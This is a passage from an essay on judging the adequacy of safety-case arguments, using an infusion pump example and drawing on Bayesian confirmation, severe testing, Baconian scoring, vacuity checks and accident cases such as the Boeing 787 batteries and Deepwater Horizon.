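The conditions that Hafver and colleagues set for "strong knowledge" are more useful as a standard because a reviewer can check them. All the evidence must support the same conclusion, and somebody must have looked for evidence against the claim. The interpretation of the evidence must be uncontroversial. The evidence must come from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or someone independent must have verified it. The people who gathered it must have used recognised methods correctly, or had independent experts approve any new ones. A team could require the evidence for a completeness claim to meet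 these conditions before it calls a strategy confirmed.

### Repairing an inadequate strategy

When a reviewer sustains a counter-hypothesis, the developers can add a subgoal, narrow the context, weaken the goal, change the system or accept the risk. Any of these can be legitimate, but each can also hide the gap. If the developers change any of the claims or the context, the strategy is new, so the reviewer has to write and test a new counter-hypothesis.

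A new subgoal is legitimate if the developers can test it without already knowing whether the goal is true. P3 is legitimate because engineers can compare the fluid leaving the tubing with the fluid the motor pushes. If the developers had instead written "nothing else makes the patient receive too much", the strategy would be deductively valid, but the new subgoal would just restate the unsolved part of G. Such a subgoal is a useful placeholder while it is marked as unsupported, but it hides the gap once somebody marks it as supported because the controller and motor passed their tests.

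Narrowing the context is legitimate if the case still covers the way people will actually use the system. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives "The system is safe on Tuesdays" as an example of narrowing it too far. Hafver and colleagues' conditions for accepting a claim as an assumption provide a practical test. Someone must be able to enforce the claim, or to notice when it stops being true and respond. Failing that, it must be reasonable to make somebody else responsible for it. A manufacturer could exclude shared infusion lines if hospitals agreed to keep the pump on its own line and checked that nurses did so. If nurses went on sharing lines, the counterexample could still occur even though the case excluded it.

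If the developers weaken the goal, they also have to check every claim above it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives this advice for authors who lack evidence for a claim, and it applies here too. For example, the developers might change G to "the controller and motor never cause the patient to receive too much". P1 and P2 may now be enough to support G, but if the claim above G is that the pump protects patients from overdoses, the new G does not support it. The gap is now one level up, where a reader is less likely to look for it.

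A weaker goal can still be the right answer. For example, the kink releases half a millilitre of stored fluid at once. At a prescribed rate of 100 millilitres an hour, the motor may push up to 1.83 millilitres in a minute, so the patient could receive 2.33 millilitres. A limit of 150% of the prescribed rate would allow 2.5. If doctors can show that one minute at 150% is harmless for every drug the pump delivers, the developers could raise the limit. They would still need a subgoal that the tubing never releases more than half a millilitre in a minute, and would still have to deal with gravity.

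When the counterexample describes a real danger, the obvious response is to change the system, and the safety case then has to mention the change. If the factory fits a new valve but the case omits it, the step from P1 and P2 to G is still inadequate. The developers also have to check that their evidence for P1 and P2 still applies to the modified pump, and that the valve does not create a new hazard, such as sticking shut and cutting off a drug the patient needs.

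Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that developers can sometimes add a monitor that detects a dangerous condition and stops it from causing harm. For the pump, this could be a flow sensor that closes a clamp. In the free flow that ECRI investigated, fluid ran at about 50 millilitres a minute. At that rate, a patient would receive the 1.83 millilitres allowed per minute in about 2.2 seconds. A sensor that took ten seconds to respond would prevent most of the overdose, but G would still be false.

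The remaining option is to leave the flaw in place and accept the risk. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this if the developers justify it by considering how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A half-millilitre surge of salt water might be an acceptable risk, but free flow of a powerful heart drug would not be.

When developers accept a risk in Assurance 2.0, the rules treat the defeater as false. G can then count as true even though everyone involved knows of a counterexample, which misleads anyone who reads only the top of the case. The strategy is still inadequate, and the developers have accepted this. They should keep the accepted defeater visible and reword G, because they no longer believe "never". An accurate wording would be "never, except for surges of up to half a millilitre when a kink opens".

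Sometimes nobody can assess the risk well enough to accept it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that Assurance 2.0 calls for a risk assessment but does not seem to provide a method for one. They study a safety case that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One claim in it is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on monitoring that detects the attack within one day.

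Barrett and colleagues suppose that some doubt remains about whether the monitoring is that fast. To assess the risk, experts would have to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much damage it would do. But the case relies on monitoring because nobody can predict what these attacks will look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience. The developer would then have to argue that the resilience is sufficient, which is a new claim with its own strategy to test.

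## How much support a failed refutation gives

One version of the infusion pump's strategy rules out only four named causes of extra flow. If reviewers look for a fifth cause and find none, that version is still undecided, but the developers have more reason to trust it than before. How much more depends mainly on how likely the reviewers were to find a fifth cause if there was one.

### Popper's asymmetry

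The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) on a logical asymmetry. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. A strategy is also a general claim, so one credible counterexample refutes it, but a thousand infusions without a counterexample do not prove it.

Popper concluded that scientists should try hard to refute their theories. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts, but he denied that this made the theory more probable or gave anyone a reason to expect it to pass the next test. Corroboration only described how the theory had done so far. One of his arguments was that a universal law covers infinitely many cases, so its probability is zero from the start, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

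Wesley Salmon objected in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that this leaves us no reason to act on a well-tested theory rather than an untested one. The objection matters for safety cases because a regulator who approves a pump is relying on how it will behave in future infusions. Engineers generally take the inductive view that Popper rejected. In the 2014 mailing-list thread *Safety Cases*, Peter Bishop of Adelard wrote that certainty may be impossible, but that failed attempts to falsify a claim can increase confidence in it. He added that UK nuclear regulators require "independent confidence building measures", which could in principle refute the claim that a system is acceptable.

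Popper's argument about zero probability is also weak here. A strategy for one pump in one kind of hospital is much narrower than a law of nature, and a company can check how many of its earlier strategies turned out to have gaps. If 70% of them were adequate, 0.70 is a reasonable starting probability for the next one.

### What Bayes's rule gives

On the Bayesian view, surviving a search raises the probability that a strategy is adequate, by an amount that anyone can calculate. Let A mean that the strategy is adequate and N that the search finds nothing. Then:

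> P(A | N) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(not A) × P(N | not A)]

P(A) is the prior probability of A, before the search. P(N | not A) is the miss rate, the probability that the search finds nothing when there is a gap. The formula assumes that the search never reports a false counterexample, which is reasonable if someone checks that all the subgoals hold in every circumstance the search reports.

If 70 of 100 strategies are adequate and 30 have a gap, a search that finds an existing gap 80% of the time exposes 24 of the 30 and misses 6. That leaves 76 strategies with no known counterexample, of which 70 are adequate, so a failed refutation raises the probability that a strategy is adequate from 0.70 to about 0.92. A search that finds an existing gap only 10% of the time exposes 3 and misses 27, so a failed refutation raises the probability only to 70/97, or about 0.72.

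Suppose a second team, also able to find 80% of existing gaps, searches the 76 survivors. If its chance of finding a gap does not depend on what the first team missed, it misses 1.2 of the 6 remaining gaps on average, and the probability rises to about 0.98. But if it has exactly the same blind spots as the first team, it misses all 6 and the probability does not change.

| Search that finds nothing | Strategies with an undetected gap | Probability that a surviving strategy is adequate |
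| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 30 | 0.70 |
| One search, finds 10% of gaps | 27 | 0.72 |
| One search, finds 80% of gaps | 6 | 0.92 |
| Two 80% searches, same blind spots | 6 | 0.92 |
| Two 80% searches, second finds half of what the first missed | 3 | 0.96 |
| Two 80% searches, independent | 1.2 | 0.98 |

The table still shows Popper's asymmetry. One counterexample would reduce the probability to zero, but a search that finds none cannot raise it to one unless the search is certain to find any gap that exists.

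The result also depends on the prior. If only 30 of the 100 strategies were adequate, the same 80% search would raise the probability to 0.68, still below the prior in the first example. A team with no record of its earlier strategies has to guess the prior, and two reviewers may guess differently. They can still agree on how strongly the search supports adequacy, because that depends only on the miss rate.

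### Would the search have exposed a gap?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, keeps Popper's emphasis on testing but drops the prior. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the results fit the claim and would very probably have fit it less well if the claim had been false. By this standard, the 80% search tests the pump's strategy fairly severely, and the 10% search barely tests it.

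How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. If reviewers study every drawing of the pump and its tubing but never visit a ward, they have severely tested the claim that no part of the tubing can store fluid and release it, but barely tested the claim that nobody on the ward can add fluid to the line. Reporting only that they "found no counterexample" hides this difference, so they should also record which kinds of gap their search could have found.

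Bayesians object that severity ignores how common gaps were before the search. Suppose 99 of every 100 first drafts from a certain company have a gap. A search that finds 80% of gaps would expose about 79 of them and miss about 20, so only one surviving draft in 21 would be adequate. A surviving draft has passed a fairly severe test but is still almost certainly flawed. Mayo replies to such examples that a group's success rate is not evidence about a particular member. That seems too strict for a regulator, who would be unwise to ignore the company's record when deciding whether to ask for another search. But the regulator also needs to know how good the search was, and a single final probability does not show that.

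Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, define probative blindness as a property of a safety activity that gives people confidence in safety "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". Rae had raised the underlying question on the mailing list three years earlier, asking which tests would reveal that a system lacked the properties it needs.

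Rae and Alexander use a more formal test to find examples in accident reports. It has three conditions: somebody carried out a specific activity, people expected it to provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs did not change. They avoid asking whether the beliefs were correct, because that usually becomes clear only in hindsight. But an excellent search could meet all three conditions if it correctly found nothing and left everyone as confident as before. The wording about disproportionate confidence is therefore more useful for judging a search that the strategy has survived.

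The inspections of the Boeing 787's batteries are a clear example of a failed refutation that gave no support. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in an aircraft parked in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had inspected every battery with a CT scanner for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, and had rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanners could not show either defect at the resolution the company used. The miss rate for these defects was therefore 100%, and a clean scan should not have changed anyone's confidence that a battery was free of them.

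In the same case, reviews by four organisations together provided little more support than a single test, because they all depended on it. GS Yuasa had driven a nail through one battery cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, used that conclusion in its risk analysis. Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's. The resulting estimate was that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the fleet's first 52,000 hours.

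A search can also expose a problem that people then explain away. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its crew tested the cement barrier in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure would have stayed low if the barrier were sound, but it kept rising. The crew decided something was squeezing the pipe from outside, repeated the test on a different line and accepted that result as a pass. In the pump example, suppose a search exposes 80% of gaps but the developers wrongly dismiss half of the counterexamples as unrealistic. They then recognize only 40% of gaps, so surviving the search raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.80 rather than 0.92.

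Rae and Alexander also describe a calculation that NASA presented before the flight preceding Columbia's last. It gave a 99% probability that no foam would break off a certain area of the fuel tank. Among other faults, it counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no loss, although on many flights nobody had observed or recorded the area's condition. A later review put the probability of foam loss at 10%. A pump manufacturer would make the same mistake if it assumed that the patient received the right amount in every infusion without a complaint. An infusion can count as a survived test only if somebody would have noticed an overdose.

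### Good's measure of evidence

Assurance 2.0 has a way to express how well evidence separates a claim from its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures, which are formulas for how strongly evidence supports a claim. (Philosophers say that evidence "confirms" a claim if it makes the claim more probable, which is much weaker than the sense of "confirmed strategy" used here.) One of these measures comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the Second World War. For a claim C and evidence E, it is:

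> Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the measure is zero. The measure is positive if the evidence favours the claim and negative if it favours the negation.

For an empty search, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is the miss rate. In base-10 logarithms, the 80% search scores log(1/0.2), or about 0.70, and the 10% search scores log(1/0.9), or about 0.05. Scores from independent searches add, so two 80% searches score about 1.40 together. A second search with the same blind spots as the first scores zero, because once the first had found nothing, the second was certain to find nothing too.

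The measure is also the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. The odds that the pump's strategy is adequate are 70 to 30 before the 80% search and 70 to 6 after it. The search multiplies the odds by five, whatever the prior, and the logarithm of 5 is 0.70.

A final probability may be high even if the evidence barely raised it. A developer who starts out 95% sure and runs the 10% search can truthfully report being more than 95% sure afterwards, even though the search added almost nothing. Some confirmation measures address this by comparing the probability before and after. Bloomfield and Rushby see a further benefit in the original form of Good's measure, which requires assessors to estimate P(E | not C) and therefore to consider a contrary point of view. For a strategy, this means supposing that the counter-hypothesis is true and estimating how likely the team would be to miss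 it.

Good also showed that evidence can fit a claim and still count against it. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This was about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim that all ravens are black is false, so Good's measure for that claim is about −1.

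The measure also shows what kind of second search to choose. After one set of tests succeeds, similar tests are likely to succeed too, whether or not the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend evidence of a different kind, such as static analysis, which examines software without running it. If two engineers have already studied the pump's drawings, watching nurses at work would probably add more than asking a third engineer to study the drawings.

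Assurance 2.0 uses these measures only for the evidence at the bottom of a case and uses logic to assess the reasoning steps above it. A search that finds no other cause could therefore support the claim that the list of four causes is complete, but it could not make an inductive step deductive.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a method for combining different kinds of evidence for one claim. If the kinds are independent, the method multiplies the doubts. Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from static analysis leaves doubts of 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5% and the combined confidence is 99.5%. If there is only 90% confidence that the two kinds are different enough, the combined confidence drops to about 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

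Without independence, two kinds of evidence that each give 49% confidence could together give anything from 49%, if they remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

In this formula, the miss rates of independent searches are multiplied. Two independent 80% searches together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of the gaps, so the probability of adequacy is 98.3%, as in the table. A reviewer who instead multiplies the doubt left after each search, 0.08 × 0.08, gets a probability of 99.4%. This is too high because each 0.08 already includes the 70% prior, so the reviewer has counted the prior twice.

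### Counting the doubts eliminated

Eliminative argumentation expresses confidence without using priors or miss rates. Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a program with four blocks of code and the claim that no block contains an error so serious that the block fails every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, so they score the claim 3|4, meaning that the test has eliminated three of four doubts. They warn against reading this score as 75%, because the test gives no information about whether the fourth block contains such an error. A score of 2|4 also can't be simplified to 1|2, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves only one. A score of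 0|4 means that all four doubts remain, not that the claim is false.

Suppose the reviewers of the pump's strategy think of four more ways fluid might reach the patient too fast, such as the patient lying on the tubing. They rule out three, so the score is 3|4. A nurse then mentions that staff sometimes flush the line with a syringe. Nobody has checked whether this could happen during an infusion, so the score becomes 3|5. The score looks worse even though the pump has not changed and the reviewers know more than before.

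Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise new doubts, and admit that most people find this disturbing at first. They answer that safety cases are always open to revision anyway, and that the score makes this visible. They also consider the number of remaining doubts more important than the total. In the pump example, that number has risen from one to two, which correctly shows that the team has more work to do. The danger is that the team could have kept the better score by not asking the nurse.

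A more basic objection is that the scores do not measure what they seem to. In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces the notation to L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it differently. One of Cohen's examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find food on blue cardboard, then varied the shape, smell and other features of the food source to rule out other explanations. Cohen ranked such variables by how likely each was to overturn a hypothesis in that field. Each test in his series had to vary a new variable as well as all the earlier ones. A grade of 3|4 meant the hypothesis had passed the third of four increasingly demanding tests.

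Cohen's grade is therefore a rank. It shows that one hypothesis has more support than another of the same kind, but not how much more, so people cannot add or subtract grades. Repeating a test cannot raise the grade, because it does not show that the hypothesis holds in a new kind of circumstance. On both Cohen's account and the Bayesian one, simulating another 10,000 infusions under the same conditions adds little or no support.

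Eliminative argumentation drops the ranking and counts the doubts, so the score depends on how people divide them. Graydon cites an example from the method's developers in which the same claim and evidence scored 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how they listed the doubts. The developers reply that one doubt remains either way, and they warn against comparing scores directly. But the number of remaining doubts also depends on the division. A reviewer could turn one remaining doubt, "someone on the ward adds fluid to the line", into three by listing a nurse, a doctor and a visitor separately.

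Counting also gives every doubt the same weight. Eliminating the more serious of two doubts should increase confidence more than eliminating the other, but either one gives a score of 1|2. The developers reply that nobody would list trivial doubts just to raise the score, but two doubts can both be worth listing and still differ greatly in importance. Graydon recommends giving the new score a different name from Cohen's and telling regulators that its validity needs careful study. Until that study is done, the list of remaining doubts seems much more useful than the score.

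*Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (Duan, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) maps the fraction of doubts eliminated to a curve that shows how uncertain that fraction is. The curve can be wide for 3|4 (three of four doubts eliminated) and narrow for 75|100, although both fractions are three quarters. This would make sense if the doubts were like a random sample, because a larger sample tells us more. But an analyst could get the narrower curve by splitting each of four doubts into 25 smaller ones, without learning anything about the system.

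### Do the numerical methods work?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, not including Baconian scoring. Most of the papers proposing these methods supported them with an example in which the method gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway pointed out that one example cannot show that a method is trustworthy but one counterexample can cast doubt on it, which is Popper's asymmetry again. They looked for inputs that would make each method give an absurd result, and stayed close to the papers' own examples so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the methods.

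They succeeded for nine of the twelve. Two of the others came without a worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third was not a suitable basis for a counterexample. Two of their results bear directly on lists of causes and hazards:

- One method calculated how well the evidence supported the claim that a system with 21 hazards was safe. Strong evidence that one of the hazards had *not* been dealt with left the support at 0.765 out of 1. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the support fell to 0.079.
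- Another method included a number for confidence that the hazard list was complete. Changing this number from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would still have been 86% confident that the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method may work well on average even if it fails in extreme cases, but say that showing this would take experiments or historical studies, which the papers do not provide. They are also unconvinced by the argument that engineers need some method and have nothing better, because a precise number may persuade people more than a vague judgement, even when the quality of both is unknown. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

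Bloomfield and Rushby say that these counterexamples do not affect their 2025 method. One reason is that they calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check and has no unresolved defeaters, so strong evidence that one hazard remained would stop the process before any calculation. When an argument covers separate hazards, they also weight each by its share of the risk. If an analyst merges 19 equally well-supported hazards and adds up their weights, the result stays the same, whereas it would change if every item on the list had equal weight.

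These are good answers to the examples, but they don't show that the numbers are accurate. The Bayesian calculation for the pump has the same limitation, because its arithmetic is correct but 0.70 and 80% are estimates. The calculation is most trustworthy for comparisons, such as whether a second search by the same people would be worth doing.

### Gaps that nobody has thought of

Reviewers can estimate how well they would recognise a kind of gap they have in mind, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that there is a kind of gap they have never imagined. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), calls the scientific version of this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. This reliably leads to the truth only if they have thought of all the serious rivals, and Stanford argues from the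 history of science that they often have not.

One of Stanford's examples is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that a parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Biologists later accepted a theory of that kind. The evidence of Darwin's time had not ruled it out, because nobody had yet proposed it for testing.

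Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that in about 20% of accidents, safety analysts had missed a hazard that a reasonable analysis should have found. The share of accidents involving unimagined hazards may be higher, because this estimate leaves out hazards that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

If no available reviewer would ever imagine 5% of the gaps in the pump example, 1.5 of the 30 strategies with a gap would survive any number of searches, so the probability of adequacy could never rise above about 0.98. If the figure were 20%, the limit would be 0.92, and the team would reach it with a single search that found every other gap. More searching by the same sort of people cannot raise this limit. Bringing in people with different knowledge might help, as might an argument that covers causes nobody has imagined, such as the argument that all the fluid must come from the bag, the tubing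 or a junction.

### When finding no alternative counts as support

Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger give a more optimistic result in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). Supporters of scientific theories that are very hard to test directly, such as string theory, sometimes argue that many capable people have looked for an alternative and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger proved that this failure can make the theory more probable, even though, unlike the usual kind of evidence, it is not something the theory predicts.

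Their argument works through the number of alternatives that exist, which nobody knows. If scientists search and find none, there are probably fewer than they had thought, and a theory with fewer rivals is more likely to be right. The proof needs five conditions:

- Once the number of alternatives is fixed, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the theory is right.
- The difficulty of finding alternatives does not depend on how many there are.
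- Scientists are no more likely to come away empty-handed when there are more alternatives, and no less likely to do so when the problem is harder.
- The theory is no more likely to be right when there are more alternatives.
- Scientists are unsure how many alternatives exist, and for at least some of the numbers they consider possible, having more alternatives makes both an empty search and the truth of the theory strictly less likely.

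For a strategy, the "alternatives" are the unlisted ways in which the subgoals could hold while the goal fails. Some of the conditions are then easy to meet. The fourth holds automatically, because the strategy is adequate exactly when there are no such ways. The condition about difficulty is the most likely to fail.

Suppose the reviewers think gaps in this kind of strategy are equally likely to be easy to find, in which case they would find 80% of them, or hard to find, in which case they would find 10%. If they find nothing, the probability that the strategy is adequate rises from 0.70 to about 0.81, and the probability that gaps are hard to find rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The more plausible it is that gaps are hard to find, the less an empty search supports the strategy.

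The calculation assumes that difficulty and the number of gaps are unrelated. They may well be related if the people who write a strategy also search it. Suppose 5 of 50 careful projects have a gap, as do 25 of 50 hurried ones. The careful teams find 80% of their gaps, and the hurried teams find none. An outsider who knows only that 30% of projects have a gap and that the average team finds 40% of gaps would calculate that a strategy with an empty search has a 0.80 probability of being adequate. But the searches expose only 4 of the 30 gaps, so the correct figure is 70 out of 96, or 0.73. The calculation needs the detection rate for projects that have gaps, and those projects may have the worst searches.

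The theorem shows that an empty search gives some support under these conditions, but not how much. To estimate this, a team could have someone outside the review take ten strategies with sound arguments, remove a necessary subgoal from each, and count how many of the gaps its reviewers find. If they find eight, a detection rate of only 10% is no longer believable, and an empty search would then justify a probability close to 0.92 rather than 0.81. This works only if the planted gaps are about as hard to find as real ones, so removing P3 would be a poor test for reviewers who have already read about free flow.

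## What remains unproved when the subgoals are only assumed

Even an exhaustive search would show only that the infusion pump meets G if P1, P2 and P3 hold. The reviewers assumed these three subgoals to test the step, so they did not test the subgoals themselves.

A confirmed strategy therefore shows only that the goal holds if the subgoals do. Similarly, a calculation can show that a bridge will carry ten lorries if its steel is of a certain grade, but rechecking the calculation doesn't establish the grade of the steel.

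### Adding up the doubts

Let the doubt about a claim be the probability that it is false. Suppose reviewers put the doubts at 0.02 for P1, 0.03 for P2, 0.05 for P3 and 0.08 for the strategy. The inequalities prove the strategy as they stand, so the 0.08 covers the chance that they do not match the wording of the claims. (P3 has already turned out to have two meanings.) The "sum of doubts" rule then guarantees confidence in G of at least

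> 1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.08) = 0.82.

The derivation is short:

1. If P1, P2 and P3 are true and the strategy is correct, G is true.
2. So if G is false, at least one of those four things has gone wrong.
3. The doubt about G is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one of the four has gone wrong.
4. That probability is no greater than the sum of the four doubts, because adding them counts any overlap more than once.

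No step assumes that the doubts are independent. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely possibilities, P1 is false in 2, P2 in 3 and P3 in 5, and the strategy is wrong in 8. Something is wrong in 18 of them if these never coincide, and in fewer if they overlap. For example, if the only overlap is that both possibilities in which P1 is false are among the 5 in which P3 is false, the total is 16.

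The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) says that Suppes established the rule in 1966 and that nobody can improve on it in general. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, the doubt about the conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about the premises. For the pump, this happens if the 18 possibilities are all different and the patient receives too much in each.

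| Situation | Guaranteed confidence in G |
| --- | --- |
| The doubts as stated | 0.82 |
| Perfect strategy, same subgoals | 0.90 |
| Same strategy, doubt about P3 cut to 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Perfect strategy, doubt about P3 raised to 0.40 | 0.55 |

Perfecting the strategy removes only 0.08 of doubt. If nobody has tested the valve properly and the doubt about P3 is 0.40, even a flawless strategy guarantees only 0.55, so the team should spend its time on the valve.

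The rule guarantees little for arguments with many parts. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that if a conclusion needs twenty premises, each with a doubt of 0.05, its probability may be zero. They suggest building in redundancy, so that the conclusion survives some errors. For example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every answer, whereas "at least 600 are Democrats" can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the sum of doubts guarantees nothing for the first conclusion, but the second has a probability of at least 79%, still without assuming independence.

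The flow sensor mentioned earlier would add redundancy to the pump if it closed its clamp quickly enough to keep the patient within the limit, whatever caused the extra flow. G would then fail only if the sensor failed *and* P1, P2 or P3 was false. If the doubt about the sensor is 0.04 and both lines of argument are valid, the doubt about G is at most 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the three subgoals alone. More review could not have produced this improvement, which comes from a new part and the evidence for it.

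### Why the true figure may be higher

The 0.82 is a minimum, partly because the doubts can overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a product rule, which multiplies the confidences and is correct when the claims are independent. For the pump it gives 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.83. They expect any good estimate to lie between the results of the two rules, but that range is too narrow when doubts have a common cause. If engineers used the same flow meter to test P2 and P3, one calibration error could make both false. In the extreme case, where every other doubt falls inside the largest one, all four things are right with probability 0.92.

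G can also hold when a subgoal is false, as with the faulty controller whose motor was too weak to exceed the limit. Inferring that G is false because a subgoal is false would therefore be denying the antecedent. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, deliberately leave such cases out of their calculation. To include them, people would have to estimate how likely the conclusion is when a premise is false, which they can rarely do reliably. Earlier methods that required such estimates sometimes gave high belief in a conclusion even when a crucial premise was known to be false.

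Leaving these cases out is sensible, but Nešić and colleagues go too far in arguing that anyone who counts them admits that the argument has an unnecessary premise. The argument from P1, P2 and P3 needs P1, even if a particular pump happens to stay within the limit without it.

Confidence of 0.82 means that there is at most a 0.18 probability that the pump can break the limit, not that 18 patients in 100 will receive too much. To get a failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the probability that a system has a dangerous fault by the probability that a faulty system fails on a given occasion. If a faulty pump over-delivers in one infusion in 1,000, the risk in any one infusion is at most 0.18 × 0.001, or 0.00018.

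A pump without the fault never breaks the limit, so by the same reasoning the probability that no infusion ever breaks it is at least 0.82, however many infusions there are. That may be far too low for a device that thousands of hospitals will use.

### Passing the test emptily

When we sum the doubts, we assume that the strategy passed its test for a good reason. A strategy can also pass because its subgoals cannot all be true together, because one of them restates the goal, or because one is so broad that it rules out every counterexample.

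**Subgoals that cannot all be true.** Engineers who verify hardware call a related problem vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a requirement that every request be followed by an acknowledgement. A system that never receives a request satisfies this requirement, even if it cannot acknowledge anything. The paper cites researchers at IBM in Haifa who found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

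The usual check is to replace part of the requirement and see whether the result changes. If "every request is followed by an explosion" passes too, there are no requests. For a safety case, the equivalent is to drop the denial of G and see whether the contradiction remains, as in the check that exposed the conflict between P1 and P4.

Subgoals can be consistent even when only a useless system satisfies them all. Suppose one team requires that the motor run only while the door is shut, and another, thinking of cleaning, requires that it run only while the door is open. Both requirements hold only if the pump never runs. The reviewer should therefore describe an ordinary infusion in which every subgoal holds. This is easy for P1, P2 and P3. The doctor prescribes 100 millilitres an hour, the controller commands 100, the motor pushes 100 and the patient receives 100.

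According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now standard in commercial model checkers. Safety cases have only partial equivalents. The software by Murugesan and colleagues can flag contradictory claims, such as one that a system has no vulnerabilities and another that it has residual security risks, but only if someone has already written a rule that the two conflict.

A subgoal can restate the goal it is meant to support. *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging* (Rushby, 2020) proposes a formal test for this. The analyst removes the suspicious premise, assumes the conclusion and the other premises, and tries to prove the removed premise. If the proof succeeds, the premise and the conclusion are equivalent given the other premises, and the argument begs the question.

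Rushby applied the test to Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. One premise, simplified, is that a thing that does not exist in reality is not the greatest thing conceivable. This is equivalent to saying that the greatest thing conceivable exists in reality, which is very nearly the conclusion, though the original wording partly hides this.

A pump manufacturer could hide a gap in the same way. Suppose that, instead of P3, the third subgoal is "whenever the patient receives fluid too fast, the controller or the motor is at fault". This is equivalent to saying that if the controller and motor are not at fault, the patient never receives fluid too fast, which is what the original, inadequate strategy claimed. The gap is hidden because the subgoal sounds like a finding from an investigation. Rushby's test exposes it because the new subgoal follows automatically from G: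 if G is true, the patient never receives fluid too fast.

P3 passes the test. At a prescribed rate of 100, suppose the controller commands 90, the motor pushes 90, and gravity brings the patient's rate to 105. G, P1 and P2 all hold but P3 does not, so P3 does not follow from the other three.

A subgoal that fails the test can still be useful, because one of two equivalent claims may be easier for engineers to test. Rushby leaves it to readers to decide whether a flagged premise matters.

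A subgoal can be so broad that it rules out every counterexample. Suppose the goal is that the pump is adequately safe, and the only subgoal is "all hazards are controlled". If a reviewer suggests free flow as a counterexample, the developers can reply that free flow is a hazard, so the subgoal would be false and the case does not count against the strategy. They can say the same about allergic reactions or anything else the reviewer suggests. The strategy passes every test, and the developers learn nothing about what they have missed.

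Rushby's test may not catch this one. A pump can be adequately safe while some trivial hazard remains uncontrolled, so the subgoal is stronger than the goal and does not follow from it. A better check is to replace the subgoal with what its evidence could show. If the evidence is a test report for each entry in the hazard log, the subgoal becomes "every hazard *in the log* is controlled". When the reviewer repeats the test, an allergic reaction missing from the log now counts as a counterexample. This replacement weakens P3 much less, because a test that compares the fluid leaving the tubing with the fluid the motor pushes would detect extra flow from a source nobody had named.

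### What an accident shows

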